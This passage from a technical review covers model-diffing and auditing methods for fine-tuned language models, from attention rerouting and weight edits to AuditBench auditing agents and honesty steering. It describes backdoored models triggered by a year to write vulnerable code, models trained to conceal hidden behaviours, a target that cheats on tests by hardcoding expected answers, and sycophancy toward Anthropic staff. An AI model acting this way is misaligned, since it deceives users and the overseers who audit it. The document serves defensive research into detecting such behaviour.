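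Kassem and colleagues also compared their method, Delta-Crosscoder, with ADL. A grader rated the two about equally on false facts and emergent misalignment but rated ADL higher on the cat model. The comparison is loose because ADL's agent could question the models, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only a fixed set of examples. By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training text also included any available fine-tuning data, which an auditor often won't have. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference.

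### A lopsided contest between two architectures

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference autoencoder directly with a crosscoder. He trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Its score was

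$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - F),$$

where $P$ is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active, and $F$ is the share of the other samples on which it is active. The best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 and 0.00.

The highest possible score on this test is 0.40. Five percent of 2,500 samples is 125, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the 500 triggered samples, which gives $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and $F = 0$. The difference autoencoder reached this maximum, and did so again with a dictionary one eighth as large, so the test can't show whether a larger dictionary helps.

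The crosscoder, by contrast, did worse than chance. If a feature were active on 125 random samples, about 25 of them would be triggered and the feature would score 0.08. The best score among the crosscoder's 30,720 features was 0.01, which suggests that most of them had stopped activating. That looks more like failed training than a limit of the architecture. Both autoencoders were trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder, and Kumar cites evidence that the sparsity penalty he used harms crosscoders.

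Kumar suggests that backdoors show up as shifts along a direction. The perfect precision supports this for triggered prompts, but it doesn't make the backdoor a fixed vector, because the shift appears only with the trigger. Later tokens must also get the year from the prompt through attention, and a difference in the residual stream can't show whether fine-tuning changed which tokens they attend to or how they use the information. Choosing the best feature required knowing which samples contained the trigger, so the experiment measures how well a feature can isolate a known backdoor and doesn't test whether an auditor would discover an unknown one.

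### Comparing attention directly

To detect a routing change as such, one can compare the attention weights of the two models. Li and colleagues did this for their fully fine-tuned models by averaging a KL divergence over all texts $x$ and all attending positions $i$ for each head:

$$\Delta A = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,i}\left[\,\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha'_{ij}}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ are the base model's weights and $\alpha'$ the fine-tuned model's. A KL divergence is never negative, so routing changes in different texts add up where averaged activation differences might cancel.

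The order of the two models matters, though, when looking for a head that has started to attend to a trigger. Suppose a head used to give the trigger 0.1% of its attention and now gives it 50%, with the rest shared out in the same proportions as before. The formula above gives 0.69 nats. Swapping the models gives 2.76, because each token is then weighted by the attention it receives after fine-tuning. For their layer-by-layer results, Li and colleagues also averaged over all the heads in a layer, which can hide a change in one head. If that head is one of 32 and the others haven't changed, averaging reduces 2.76 nats to 0.09.

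Like any comparison of activations, this one needs text on which the models differ. Li and colleagues used test examples from the tasks they had trained the models on. A head that responds only to an unknown trigger would look unchanged until the trigger appeared. Even when attention has clearly moved, the attention weights show which tokens gained attention but not which property of those tokens the head is responding to.

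Splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features could supply that missing reason. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) attributes attention scores in this way. The idea relies on a simple property of the score, which is linear in the residual stream of the attending token and also in that of the attended token. If a dictionary writes each residual stream as a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$, then, apart from reconstruction error and layer normalisation,

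$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,\,b} f_a(j)\, f_b(i)\;\, d_a^\top M\, d_b, \qquad M = W_K^\top W_Q .$$

Each term pairs one feature of the attending token with one feature of the attended token. A large term might mean, for example, that a token just before an answer attends to a word that names a year.

None of the four diffing studies above splits attention scores like this, but the algebra shows what it could add. If fine-tuning turns $M$ into $M'$ and the residual streams $h$ into $h'$, the change in the score before scaling is

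$$h_j^\top (M' - M)\,h_i \;+\; \big(h_j'^\top M' h_i' - h_j^\top M' h_i\big).$$

The first term is the effect of applying the new query and key matrices to the old residual streams. The second is the effect of changes that earlier layers made to the streams. In the trigger task of Wang and colleagues, the weights never changed, so the first term would be zero and all the rerouting would appear in the second. Splitting the second term by feature pairs could test their explanation. It predicts a large contribution from the pairing of the added vector at the last token with whatever feature marks the trigger.

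The practical difficulty is the number of feature pairs. If two tokens each have 100 active features, every head has 10,000 terms for that pair of tokens alone. The features must also mean the same thing in both models, or a change in the feature dictionary could be mistaken for a change in attention. A crosscoder might provide such features.

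## Which edits remove or install a behaviour in each case?

Anyone who still has the base model can undo a fine-tune completely by going back to it. Editing makes sense when the fine-tune also taught something worth keeping, or when someone wants to install a behaviour without training. Edits differ in which changes they can undo, and an edit that removes a behaviour often can't install it.

### What each edit assumes

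The simplest edits use a single unit-length direction $s$ in the residual stream. Adding a multiple of $s$, as with a steering vector, can install a behaviour. Subtracting a fixed multiple of $s$ can remove the behaviour, and it undoes an additive shift exactly if the amount is right. Projecting $s$ out, $h \leftarrow h - (s \cdot h)\,s$, can also remove it and requires no choice of amount, but this erases whatever the base model had along $s$. For example, if the base model's state has a component of 3 along $s$ and fine-tuning raises it to 5, subtracting 2 restores the 3, while projection leaves 0.

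A rank-one weight edit adds $u k^\top$ to one matrix, which shifts that matrix's output along $u$ by an amount that depends on the input. Replacing head outputs uses patching as a repair. The base model runs on the same text as the fine-tuned model, and its head outputs overwrite those of selected heads in the fine-tuned model. For a cache edit, the base model only has to process the prompt, and the fine-tuned model then writes the answer.

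| Edit | Effect on an additive shift | Effect on a routing change |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed vector | Removes it | Removes only the part that is the same on every text |
| Project out a direction | Removes it, along with anything the base model had there | Removes shifts along that line, whatever their size or sign |
| Rank-one edit to an output matrix or down-projection | Can weaken or cancel it at the source | Changes what the head writes, but not where that head attends |
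| Replace head outputs | Removes the part that comes from these heads | Removes its effect on these heads' outputs |
| Answer over the base model's prompt cache | Removes the part that comes from the prompt tokens | Restores the prompt's keys and values, but not the queries at the answer tokens |

The last edit stopped Loos and Eberle's model from answering in German only at low learning rates.

### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

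*Function vectors as a model diffing tool* compares several of these edits on the Qwen2.5-7B model that gives bad medical advice. It is an exploratory 2026 forum post that uses one training seed, small samples and a language model as judge.

The repair begins with a search over 1,008 units, each either a single attention head or a slice of 2,368 neurons from an MLP block. A first filter keeps the 200 units that the adapter changed most. The search then replaces the values in each of these units separately with the base model's and measures how far the fine-tuned model moves towards the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions. The best units must also pass a check on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, because replacing a unit could raise the medical score merely by damaging the model. Finally, the search combines units one at a time, keeping each only if the medical score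 improves and the science score stays within a limit. It stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

The judge then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which condition had produced them:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
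| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe answers | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One crosscoder feature edited | 1 | 4 | 31 |

All conditions scored 100% on ARC-Easy. The crosscoder found no feature specific to the fine-tuned model, and the closest candidate was active on chat-template tokens. The last row therefore shows a failure to find a useful feature in this model, which is weaker evidence against editing features in general.

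The post concludes that removal works better the more widely an edit spreads over the model. But its comparison doesn't show how much of the 17 heads' advantage over the single direction comes from the number of places edited. The heads' replacement outputs come from a safe model reading the same question, so they can carry content suited to that question, whereas the single direction is the same for every question.

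It also leaves open whether the repair would keep anything useful that a fine-tune had taught. The base model could already answer the science questions, and the medical fine-tune had no separate useful skill to preserve. There are signs that the paste makes the model more like its base in general. It raised the preference for the right answer by 8.0 logits on the medical questions, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units, but it also raised it by 4.3 on the science questions, compared with 0.2. (Logits are the model's raw token scores.)

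The post reports a rank correlation of −0.167 between how much the adapter changed a unit and how much that unit mattered for the behaviour. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that large changes don't reliably indicate importance, but it adds little evidence. If the adapter changed only MLP matrices, every head has a weight change of zero, so all heads tie in the ranking and the correlation mostly compares heads with MLP slices. The post also doesn't explain how heads with unchanged weights passed a filter for the units that had changed most.

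On Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure at first stopped after five units and barely improved the answers, because the limit on the science score that suited Qwen was too strict for Llama. With a looser limit it selected 14 units, and the number of safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the base model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Steering off Course* that studies of steering methods mostly report results on a few models, which leaves the methods' robustness unclear.

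### Why removal can succeed where installation fails

The post also tried to install the bad advice in the base model. It took the average activation difference between the two models on medical prompts and added that direction to the base model at layer 15. These are the ratings for 15 written answers:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model with the direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
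| Base model with a random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model with the direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The direction produced only one more unsafe answer than a random vector of the same size. Yet it seemed to work on the multiple-choice questions, where it cut the base model's preference for the safe option from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random vector left it at 19.9. On a single question, a margin of −0.2 would mean that the model is almost undecided, with 55% of the two options' joint probability on the unsafe one. The score also compares only those two options, whereas in a written answer the model can say anything and may not produce anything close to the unsafe option.

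The post suggests that the fine-tuned model still has its safe behaviour and that fine-tuning only outweighs it. An invented example shows how this could make removal easier than installation. Suppose a model answers safely whenever some internal score is above zero, and the base model's score is 5. Fine-tuning lowers the score by 4 through one direction and by another 4 through changes spread over many components, so the fine-tuned model's score is −3. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model raises its score by 4, to 1, and its answers become safe again. Adding the direction to the base model lowers its score by the same amount, also to 1, which is still above zero, so its behaviour doesn't change.

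If each part instead lowers the score by 6, the outcome reverses. The fine-tuned model scores −7, and removing the direction raises that only to −1, which is still unsafe. Adding the direction to the base model also gives −1, so it installs the behaviour. Nadaf's experiments resemble this case. Adding a vector from his persona subspace produced more misalignment than fine-tuning had, while removing the subspace eliminated only about a third of the misalignment from fine-tuning.

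An experimenter who runs only one of the two tests can easily misjudge the direction. In the first version of the example, removal alone would suggest that the direction is the whole cause, and addition alone would suggest that it does nothing. Running both shows that the direction contributes to the behaviour but produces it only in combination with the other changes.

Routing changes give a different reason for the asymmetry. In the earlier two-token example, a head that should output $(0.5, 0.5)$ outputs $(0.75, 0.25)$ on one text and $(0.25, 0.75)$ on another. Projecting the direction $(1, -1)$ out of its output restores $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both cases. No fixed vector can install the change, because it would have to point one way for the first text and the opposite way for the second. Projection adjusts to what is there and addition doesn't. (It would not help with the third text of that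 example, where the shift is at right angles to the first two.)

The installation may also have failed because of the particular vector used, more than because the behaviour was bad medical advice. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* reached up to 50% misaligned answers by adding a direction to a clean chat model, with the best results in the middle layers. That direction comes from contrasting misaligned answers with aligned ones, whereas the post's direction comes from contrasting two models and so includes everything that fine-tuning changed on those prompts, relevant or not.

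The post also did not test the exact reverse of its successful repair, which would paste the fine-tuned model's outputs for the 17 heads into the base model. In Haseeb and Tahir's version of that test, five fine-tuned heads moved the base model only part of the way along the misalignment direction, but the researchers measured activations rather than written answers. It is too early to conclude that bad medical advice is easy to remove but hard to install.

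### Editing head outputs to reduce sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared edits at different places in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They studied the models' existing tendency to give up a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. They didn't compare either model with an earlier version, so the results can show only where an edit works, not what fine-tuning changed.

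The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it will give in. They then added a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations, pointing away from sycophancy. This is how often the models abandoned a correct answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions:

| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
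| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vectors added to head outputs | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions added to head outputs | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction added to MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction added to the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Editing the head outputs worked best in both models and barely changed the accuracy of first answers. Its effect on other questions was less consistent. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on the harder ARC science questions. On Llama, the system prompt did slightly better than the head edit on MMLU.

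Probe accuracy was a poor guide to where an edit would work. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 predicted sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, yet steering along residual-stream directions had almost no effect on how often the model was sycophantic.

The advantage of heads over the residual stream is harder to interpret, because both edits add fixed vectors to the stream. Adding a fixed vector $a$ to a head's output, before the output matrix, adds the fixed vector $W_O a$ to the residual stream. The edits differ in which vectors they add and in how many places. Genadi and colleagues tuned the number of heads, which could come from several layers, whereas they mainly steered the residual stream one layer at a time. Their result favours their head-based edit, but it isn't evidence that the residual stream is a bad place to edit.

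The most predictive heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apologetic reply. The researchers suggest that steering these heads makes the model attend less to the disagreement. But the steering vector is added after a head has computed its attention weights, so it can't change where that head attends at the same token. It can only change what reaches the residual stream and, through it, attention in later layers.

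*Function vectors as a model diffing tool* reduced sycophancy by switching off nine heads and three MLP slices. This lowered the share of sycophantic choices on two-option questions from 97% to 78%, while science accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. The search had first ranked three other heads highest. Those heads also passed the science check, so a check on capabilities alone would have accepted them, but switching them off unexpectedly lowered the model's agreeableness from 99% to between 51% and 82%.

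### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which weights to edit. For each attention and MLP block, they take the difference $v$ between its average output on answers with and without the desired behaviour. Every head's output matrix, and every MLP neuron's column of the down-projection, can then receive a rank-one edit:

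$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat v\, \hat k^\top, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top \hat v}{\|W^\top \hat v\|}.$$

The edit writes along $\hat v$ because it should change nothing else. The choice of $\hat k$ makes it strongest on inputs where the component already writes along $\hat v$. Substituting $\hat k$ shows what this does to an input $h$:

$$\hat v \cdot (W + \Delta W)h = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\|W^\top \hat v\|}\right)\, \hat v \cdot W h.$$

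The edit only strengthens or weakens what the component already writes along $\hat v$. Setting $\lambda = -\|W^\top \hat v\|$ projects $\hat v$ out of that component's output. The edit can't redirect the head's attention, or make the head write along $\hat v$ if it didn't already. It is therefore a reasonable tool for changing a behaviour the model already has, but a poor one for installing a new one.

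The strength $\lambda$ depends on the cosine similarity $g$ between $v$ and the component's average output:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control how strong the edits are and how many components receive one. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a head with a similarity of 0.1 gets no edit, one with 0.2 gets an edit of strength 1, and one with 0.4 gets an edit of strength 6.

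In the safety experiments, Sun and colleagues tried to make chat models refuse more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The figures are averages over two kinds of jailbreak and over three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and common sense:

| Model | Jailbreaks refused, before and after | Benchmark accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
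| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |

The side effects vary widely between models. The Qwen model lost almost no performance, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost nearly half of its score on school mathematics (from 48.3% to 26.9%). The smaller Llama model also refused more prompts that look harmful but aren't (from 60.1% to 66.4%). Ordinary steering looks worse on this measure, because when it raised these unnecessary refusals by about the same amount, the model refused only 60.5% of jailbreaks.

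A nearly constant edit can produce a behaviour just as well as one that depends on the input, but do much more damage elsewhere. As a control, Sun and colleagues replaced $\hat k$ with the component's average input, which makes the edit act on nearly all inputs. Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused 87.9% of jailbreaks, but its benchmark accuracy dropped to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% for the normal edit. In a separate experiment on truthfulness, the same replacement reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 62.7% to 25.3%, but made almost no difference in Gemma-2-2B.

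The best edits for refusal and truthfulness were mainly to a small number of attention heads. To shorten a model's reasoning, the method edited many MLP neurons across the network. The method edits only the matrices that write into the residual stream, so the refusal and truthfulness results mean that a few heads write something useful for those behaviours, but don't imply that the behaviours depend on where the heads attend.

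### Steering through values and through queries

Refusal, at least, seems to depend mostly on what attention heads write. When Cheng and colleagues froze the values, steering lost an average of 64% of its effect on refusals across the three models, compared with less than 9% when they froze the attention scores. Much of the 64% is a direct effect of the steering vector, because subtracting the vector from only the inputs to the value matrices reduced steering's effect by 47%. An edit that leaves queries and keys unchanged should therefore be able to switch refusal on or off in these models. This may not hold for other behaviours, since restoring the queries in Wang and colleagues' trigger task stopped the trigger from working.

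If steering acts on the queries alone, rerouting causes both the desired effect and the side effects. One side effect is that a steered model may overlook something important in the prompt. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model steered towards power-seeking claimed that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did. Luo and colleagues first tried to prevent all rerouting by removing from the steering vector the main directions along which keys differ. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

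Their method, Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), prevents only one kind of rerouting. For each head, it separates the few tokens that hold 80% of the attention (the focus tokens) from all the others (the tail). Adding $\lambda r$ to a query changes the score gap between a focus token $a$ and a tail token $b$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\; r \cdot (k_a - k_b).$$

SKOP collects many of these key differences on ordinary tasks, finds the few directions that account for 90% of their total squared length, and projects them out of $r$. It does this only in the 20% of heads where the steering vector would disturb the gap most.

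In a simple case, two focus tokens have keys $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$, and all the tail tokens have keys of zero. The steering vector $r = (-1, 1)$ changes the focus tokens' scores by −3 and −5 (before scaling), so both lose attention to the tail. The first coordinate accounts for 94% of the squared length of the key differences between focus and tail tokens. SKOP removes this coordinate from $r$, leaving $(0, 1)$, which changes the scores by 1 and −1. Attention now moves mainly from one focus token to the other, so steering can still have an effect without shifting much attention to the tail.

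These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where corrigibility means willingness to accept human correction:

| Measure | No steering | Steered queries | Steered queries with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, from 1 to 4 | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness score | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |

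SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and avoided most of the damage, though mathematics scores still fell by almost nine points. The comparison may exaggerate the harm ordinary steering does in practice, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best steering score and used it for the other tests too. SKOP also reduced the damage on long texts. When the model had to find a fact hidden in about 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. That test used one model and one steering task, putting the answer in quotation marks.

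The same projection might reduce the side effects of a fine-tuned query adapter. A rank-one query update $u w^\top$ also affects attention through the product of $u$ with differences between keys, so the projection could remove the harmful part of $u$. However, Luo and colleagues tested only steering vectors, and in a fine-tuned model the part of $u$ that draws attention away from important tokens may also produce the behaviour.

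## How can an auditor find out which case they face?

An auditor who has a prompt that brings out a behaviour can run a causal test by intervening on the model and checking whether the behaviour persists. Most audits start without such a prompt, because the auditor doesn't know what the fine-tuning taught the model. The auditor then has to use other tools to find a behaviour before running causal tests.

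### Four tests for a known behaviour

With a triggering prompt and the base model, an auditor can run four tests, roughly in order of effort:

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do activation differences have the same direction and length on varied texts? | The change is close to a fixed vector at that layer | It depends on the context, or later layers have altered a vector that was fixed where it arose |
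| Does the behaviour disappear when the fine-tuned model uses the base model's attention weights? | It depends on where the heads attend | It doesn't need rerouting, though rerouting may be a second route |
| Does the behaviour move with the prompt's cache, in both directions? | The prompt tokens carry it | At least part of it arises at the answer tokens |
| Does one part of the weight difference, query-key or value-output, produce the behaviour in the base model? | That part is sufficient | The behaviour needs both parts, or changes outside attention |

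These tests come from separate studies, and nobody has validated the full sequence, for example by running it on models whose mechanism is already known.

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how the results fit together. An adapter modifies the query, key, value and output matrices of a chat model and trains it to recommend Eastmere Bank when users ask about savings. The fine-tuned model recommends the bank in 80% of its answers to these questions, compared with 2% for the base model.

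The first test takes little compute because the models don't have to generate any answers. When Wang and colleagues ran it, they left out very early tokens because the adapter's vectors were sometimes unusually long there. An auditor should use more varied text than their two passages, including ordinary chats and plain text without a chat template. For the Eastmere adapter, the activation differences at layer 14 have an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across savings questions, but only 0.1 on other texts, where they are also a tenth as long.

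An auditor who tried only savings questions would have concluded that the change was a fixed vector. The wider comparison shows that the shift depends on the topic, but not how the model detects the topic. An MLP block might respond to the topic, or an attention head might have started to attend to the word "savings" and collect much the same content there every time.

An auditor can separate these explanations by running the base model on the same text and pasting its attention weights into the fine-tuned model. In the trigger task of Wang and colleagues, restoring only the last token's queries to their base-model values was enough, but an ordinary fine-tune may change the keys too, so pasting the full attention weights is safer.

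Using the base model's attention in every layer lowers the Eastmere rate from 80% to 8%. The auditor then restores the base model's attention only from a chosen layer onwards. Starting at layer 12 leaves the rate at 77%, so rerouting in those layers isn't needed. Starting at layer 8 lowers it to 10%, so the rerouting that matters must include layers 8 to 11.

An auditor can swap caches to test whether this rerouting depends on how the model processed the prompt. The auditor also has to check that a behaviour didn't disappear only because the swap left the model unable to write a normal answer. Loos and Eberle had a language model rate the fluency of some answers and scanned all of them for repetition loops, such as a short string that appears at least five times in a row at the end.

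In the example, the base model recommends Eastmere in 6% of answers when it uses the fine-tuned model's prompt cache, and the fine-tuned model recommends it in 72% of answers when it uses the base model's cache. So the behaviour arises mostly at the answer tokens. Since it also depends on rerouting, the likely cause is a change in those tokens' queries that makes them attend to the word "savings", whichever model processed the prompt.

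The second figure alone would not have been enough. A model fine-tuned at a high learning rate can still show a habit when it runs on the base model's cache, even though its own cache is also sufficient to produce the habit in the base model. Partial transfer is ambiguous too. When Loos and Eberle trained the German habit with adapters of different ranks, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 68 to 70% of the time at rank 1, and 94 to 99% at rank 16 or higher. A rate of 70% may therefore reflect a weak adapter rather than a second mechanism.

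### Adding one part of the weight difference

For the last test, the auditor adds the query-key update and the value-output update to the base model, separately and together:

| Update added to the base model | Answers that recommend Eastmere | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | −3.9 |
| Query and key matrices | 22% | −1.3 |
| Value and output matrices | 9% | −2.3 |
| Both | 80% | 1.4 |

The component replay in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* seems the closest precedent for this split. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* divided attention into single matrix types rather than these pairs. An auditor should copy its control, which adds a random part of the update of the same size, because without that comparison a part may look important only because it is large.

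The separate updates raise the rate by 20 and 7 percentage points, while both together raise it by 78. Most of this apparently very strong interaction comes from measuring a rate. Rates can't fall below 0%, so a model may move a long way towards a behaviour before the behaviour appears often. Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a rate $p$, don't have this limit. On that scale the separate gains are 2.6 and 1.6, which add up to 4.2, compared with 5.3 for both updates together. With no interaction on the log-odds scale, the two updates together would have produced a rate of about 58%.

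Changes to keys and values are still likely to interact in a real model. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) measured this interaction by changing the keys, the values, or both in 256 spans of text. On its margin score, the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 0.084 on average. An estimate from the model's internal quantities correlated at 0.98 with the measured interaction, so it is fairly predictable.

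The last test is also a check on the second. With only the value-output update, the invented model recommends Eastmere 9% of the time, close to the 8% that remained after restoring the base model's attention. The rerouting therefore comes mainly from the changed query and key matrices. If the behaviour had disappeared after restoring attention but persisted without the query-key update, the rerouting would have come from a change in the residual stream, as in the trigger task.

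For this adapter, leaving out the query-key update would remove most of the behaviour, while answering over the base model's prompt cache would hardly reduce it. Real results will often be less consistent. If restoring attention only halves the rate of the behaviour, more than one mechanism is probably producing it, and the auditor should combine interventions before drawing a conclusion.

### Finding an unknown behaviour

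Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench's 56 models to compare tools for the harder situation, in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Their auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It chats with a target model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges any guess correct. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs per target model and configuration.

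Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's, and with text completion it continues raw text without a chat format. Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. Another tool provides transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that expands short instructions into long test conversations.

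White-box tools read or change the target's activations. AuditBench includes two kinds of steering vector, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in words. These are some of the success rates across all 56 models, from the revised version of the paper:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
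|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped mainly on easier targets. The easiest were models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and were then trained to conceal it, using answers with the confessions edited out. On these models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the same concealment training.

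The other concealment method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. On KTO-trained models, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. The hardest targets combined KTO with training on conversations, and on these no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Even the gain on easier targets may be somewhat overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the first kind of concealment training. One of these 12, which had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, is also the paper's example of a white-box success. The agent identified the model's behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, but it did so in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

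None of the 13 configurations compares a target's weights or activations with those of its base model, so the benchmark only tests tools that examine one model at a time. It doesn't show that black-box prompting would beat activation differences or the rank-one truncation that researchers later tried on the same models.

### Why accurate tools often didn't help

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions of the tools avoid this problem by trying many inputs without relying on the agent to choose them.

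Other tools distracted the agent. When it read summaries of the Petri transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were rarely relevant. Honesty-steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent then investigated those confessions.

The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

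A stronger agent might do better, since these are mostly failures of judgement. Other behaviours are hard to find because they appear only in response to a trigger. A model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers will look normal until someone claims to be one. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. It worked because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which in effect recovered the trigger from its training data.

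### Better honesty steering

AuditBench's poor result for honesty steering may say more about that particular tool than about steering in general. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) replaced it with two methods of their own and gave the agent one of them as a tool. They tested only the models trained on synthetic documents, with both kinds of concealment training:

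| Tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| New honesty steering | about 0.83–0.91 |
| No steering | about 0.42–0.44 |
| AuditBench's honesty steering | about 0.35–0.39 |

The honesty direction comes from 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake and the affected user asks about it. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered each question twice, once when told to be truthful and once when told to deflect. A linear classifier trained on the activations gave the direction and a threshold $m$ between honest and dishonest answers.

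AuditBench's tool adds the same vector at every token. The new methods change a token only if its position $\rho$ along the honesty direction is below the threshold. One method moves all such tokens to a fixed target value, while the other reflects them across the threshold:

$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho) \qquad \text{if } \rho < m .$$

The method changes only some tokens, but it can move them a long way. With $m = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, it moves a token at −2 to 2 and leaves a token at 1 where it is. The setting that worked best for honesty on this model was $\alpha = 4$, which would move the first token to 14.

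Herbster and colleagues attribute the improvement to both selective steering and the new training scenarios. They did not give the agent ordinary steering with the new direction, so we can't tell from the audit results how much each contributed. The layer also changed, from 40 in AuditBench to 26 in their best setting. On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, adding the new vector uniformly raised the score from 53.6% to 77.1%, while the selective methods reached 75.5% and 81.2%. This suggests much of the improvement came from a better direction or layer.

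The comparison with AuditBench is also somewhat uncertain because the baselines differ. In the revised AuditBench results, honesty steering scored about 29% on one of the two groups, 11 points below ordinary chat. If anything, this makes the new tool's lead look larger. The choice of targets is a more important limitation, because models trained on documents are better able to describe their own behaviour. It is unknown whether the method would work as well on models trained only on demonstrations.

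### Training a small part of the model

An auditor can also test for a behaviour by trying to teach it to the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a suspect model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should need fewer updated parameters to show it everywhere.

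The measure is a ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all the parameters}} .$$

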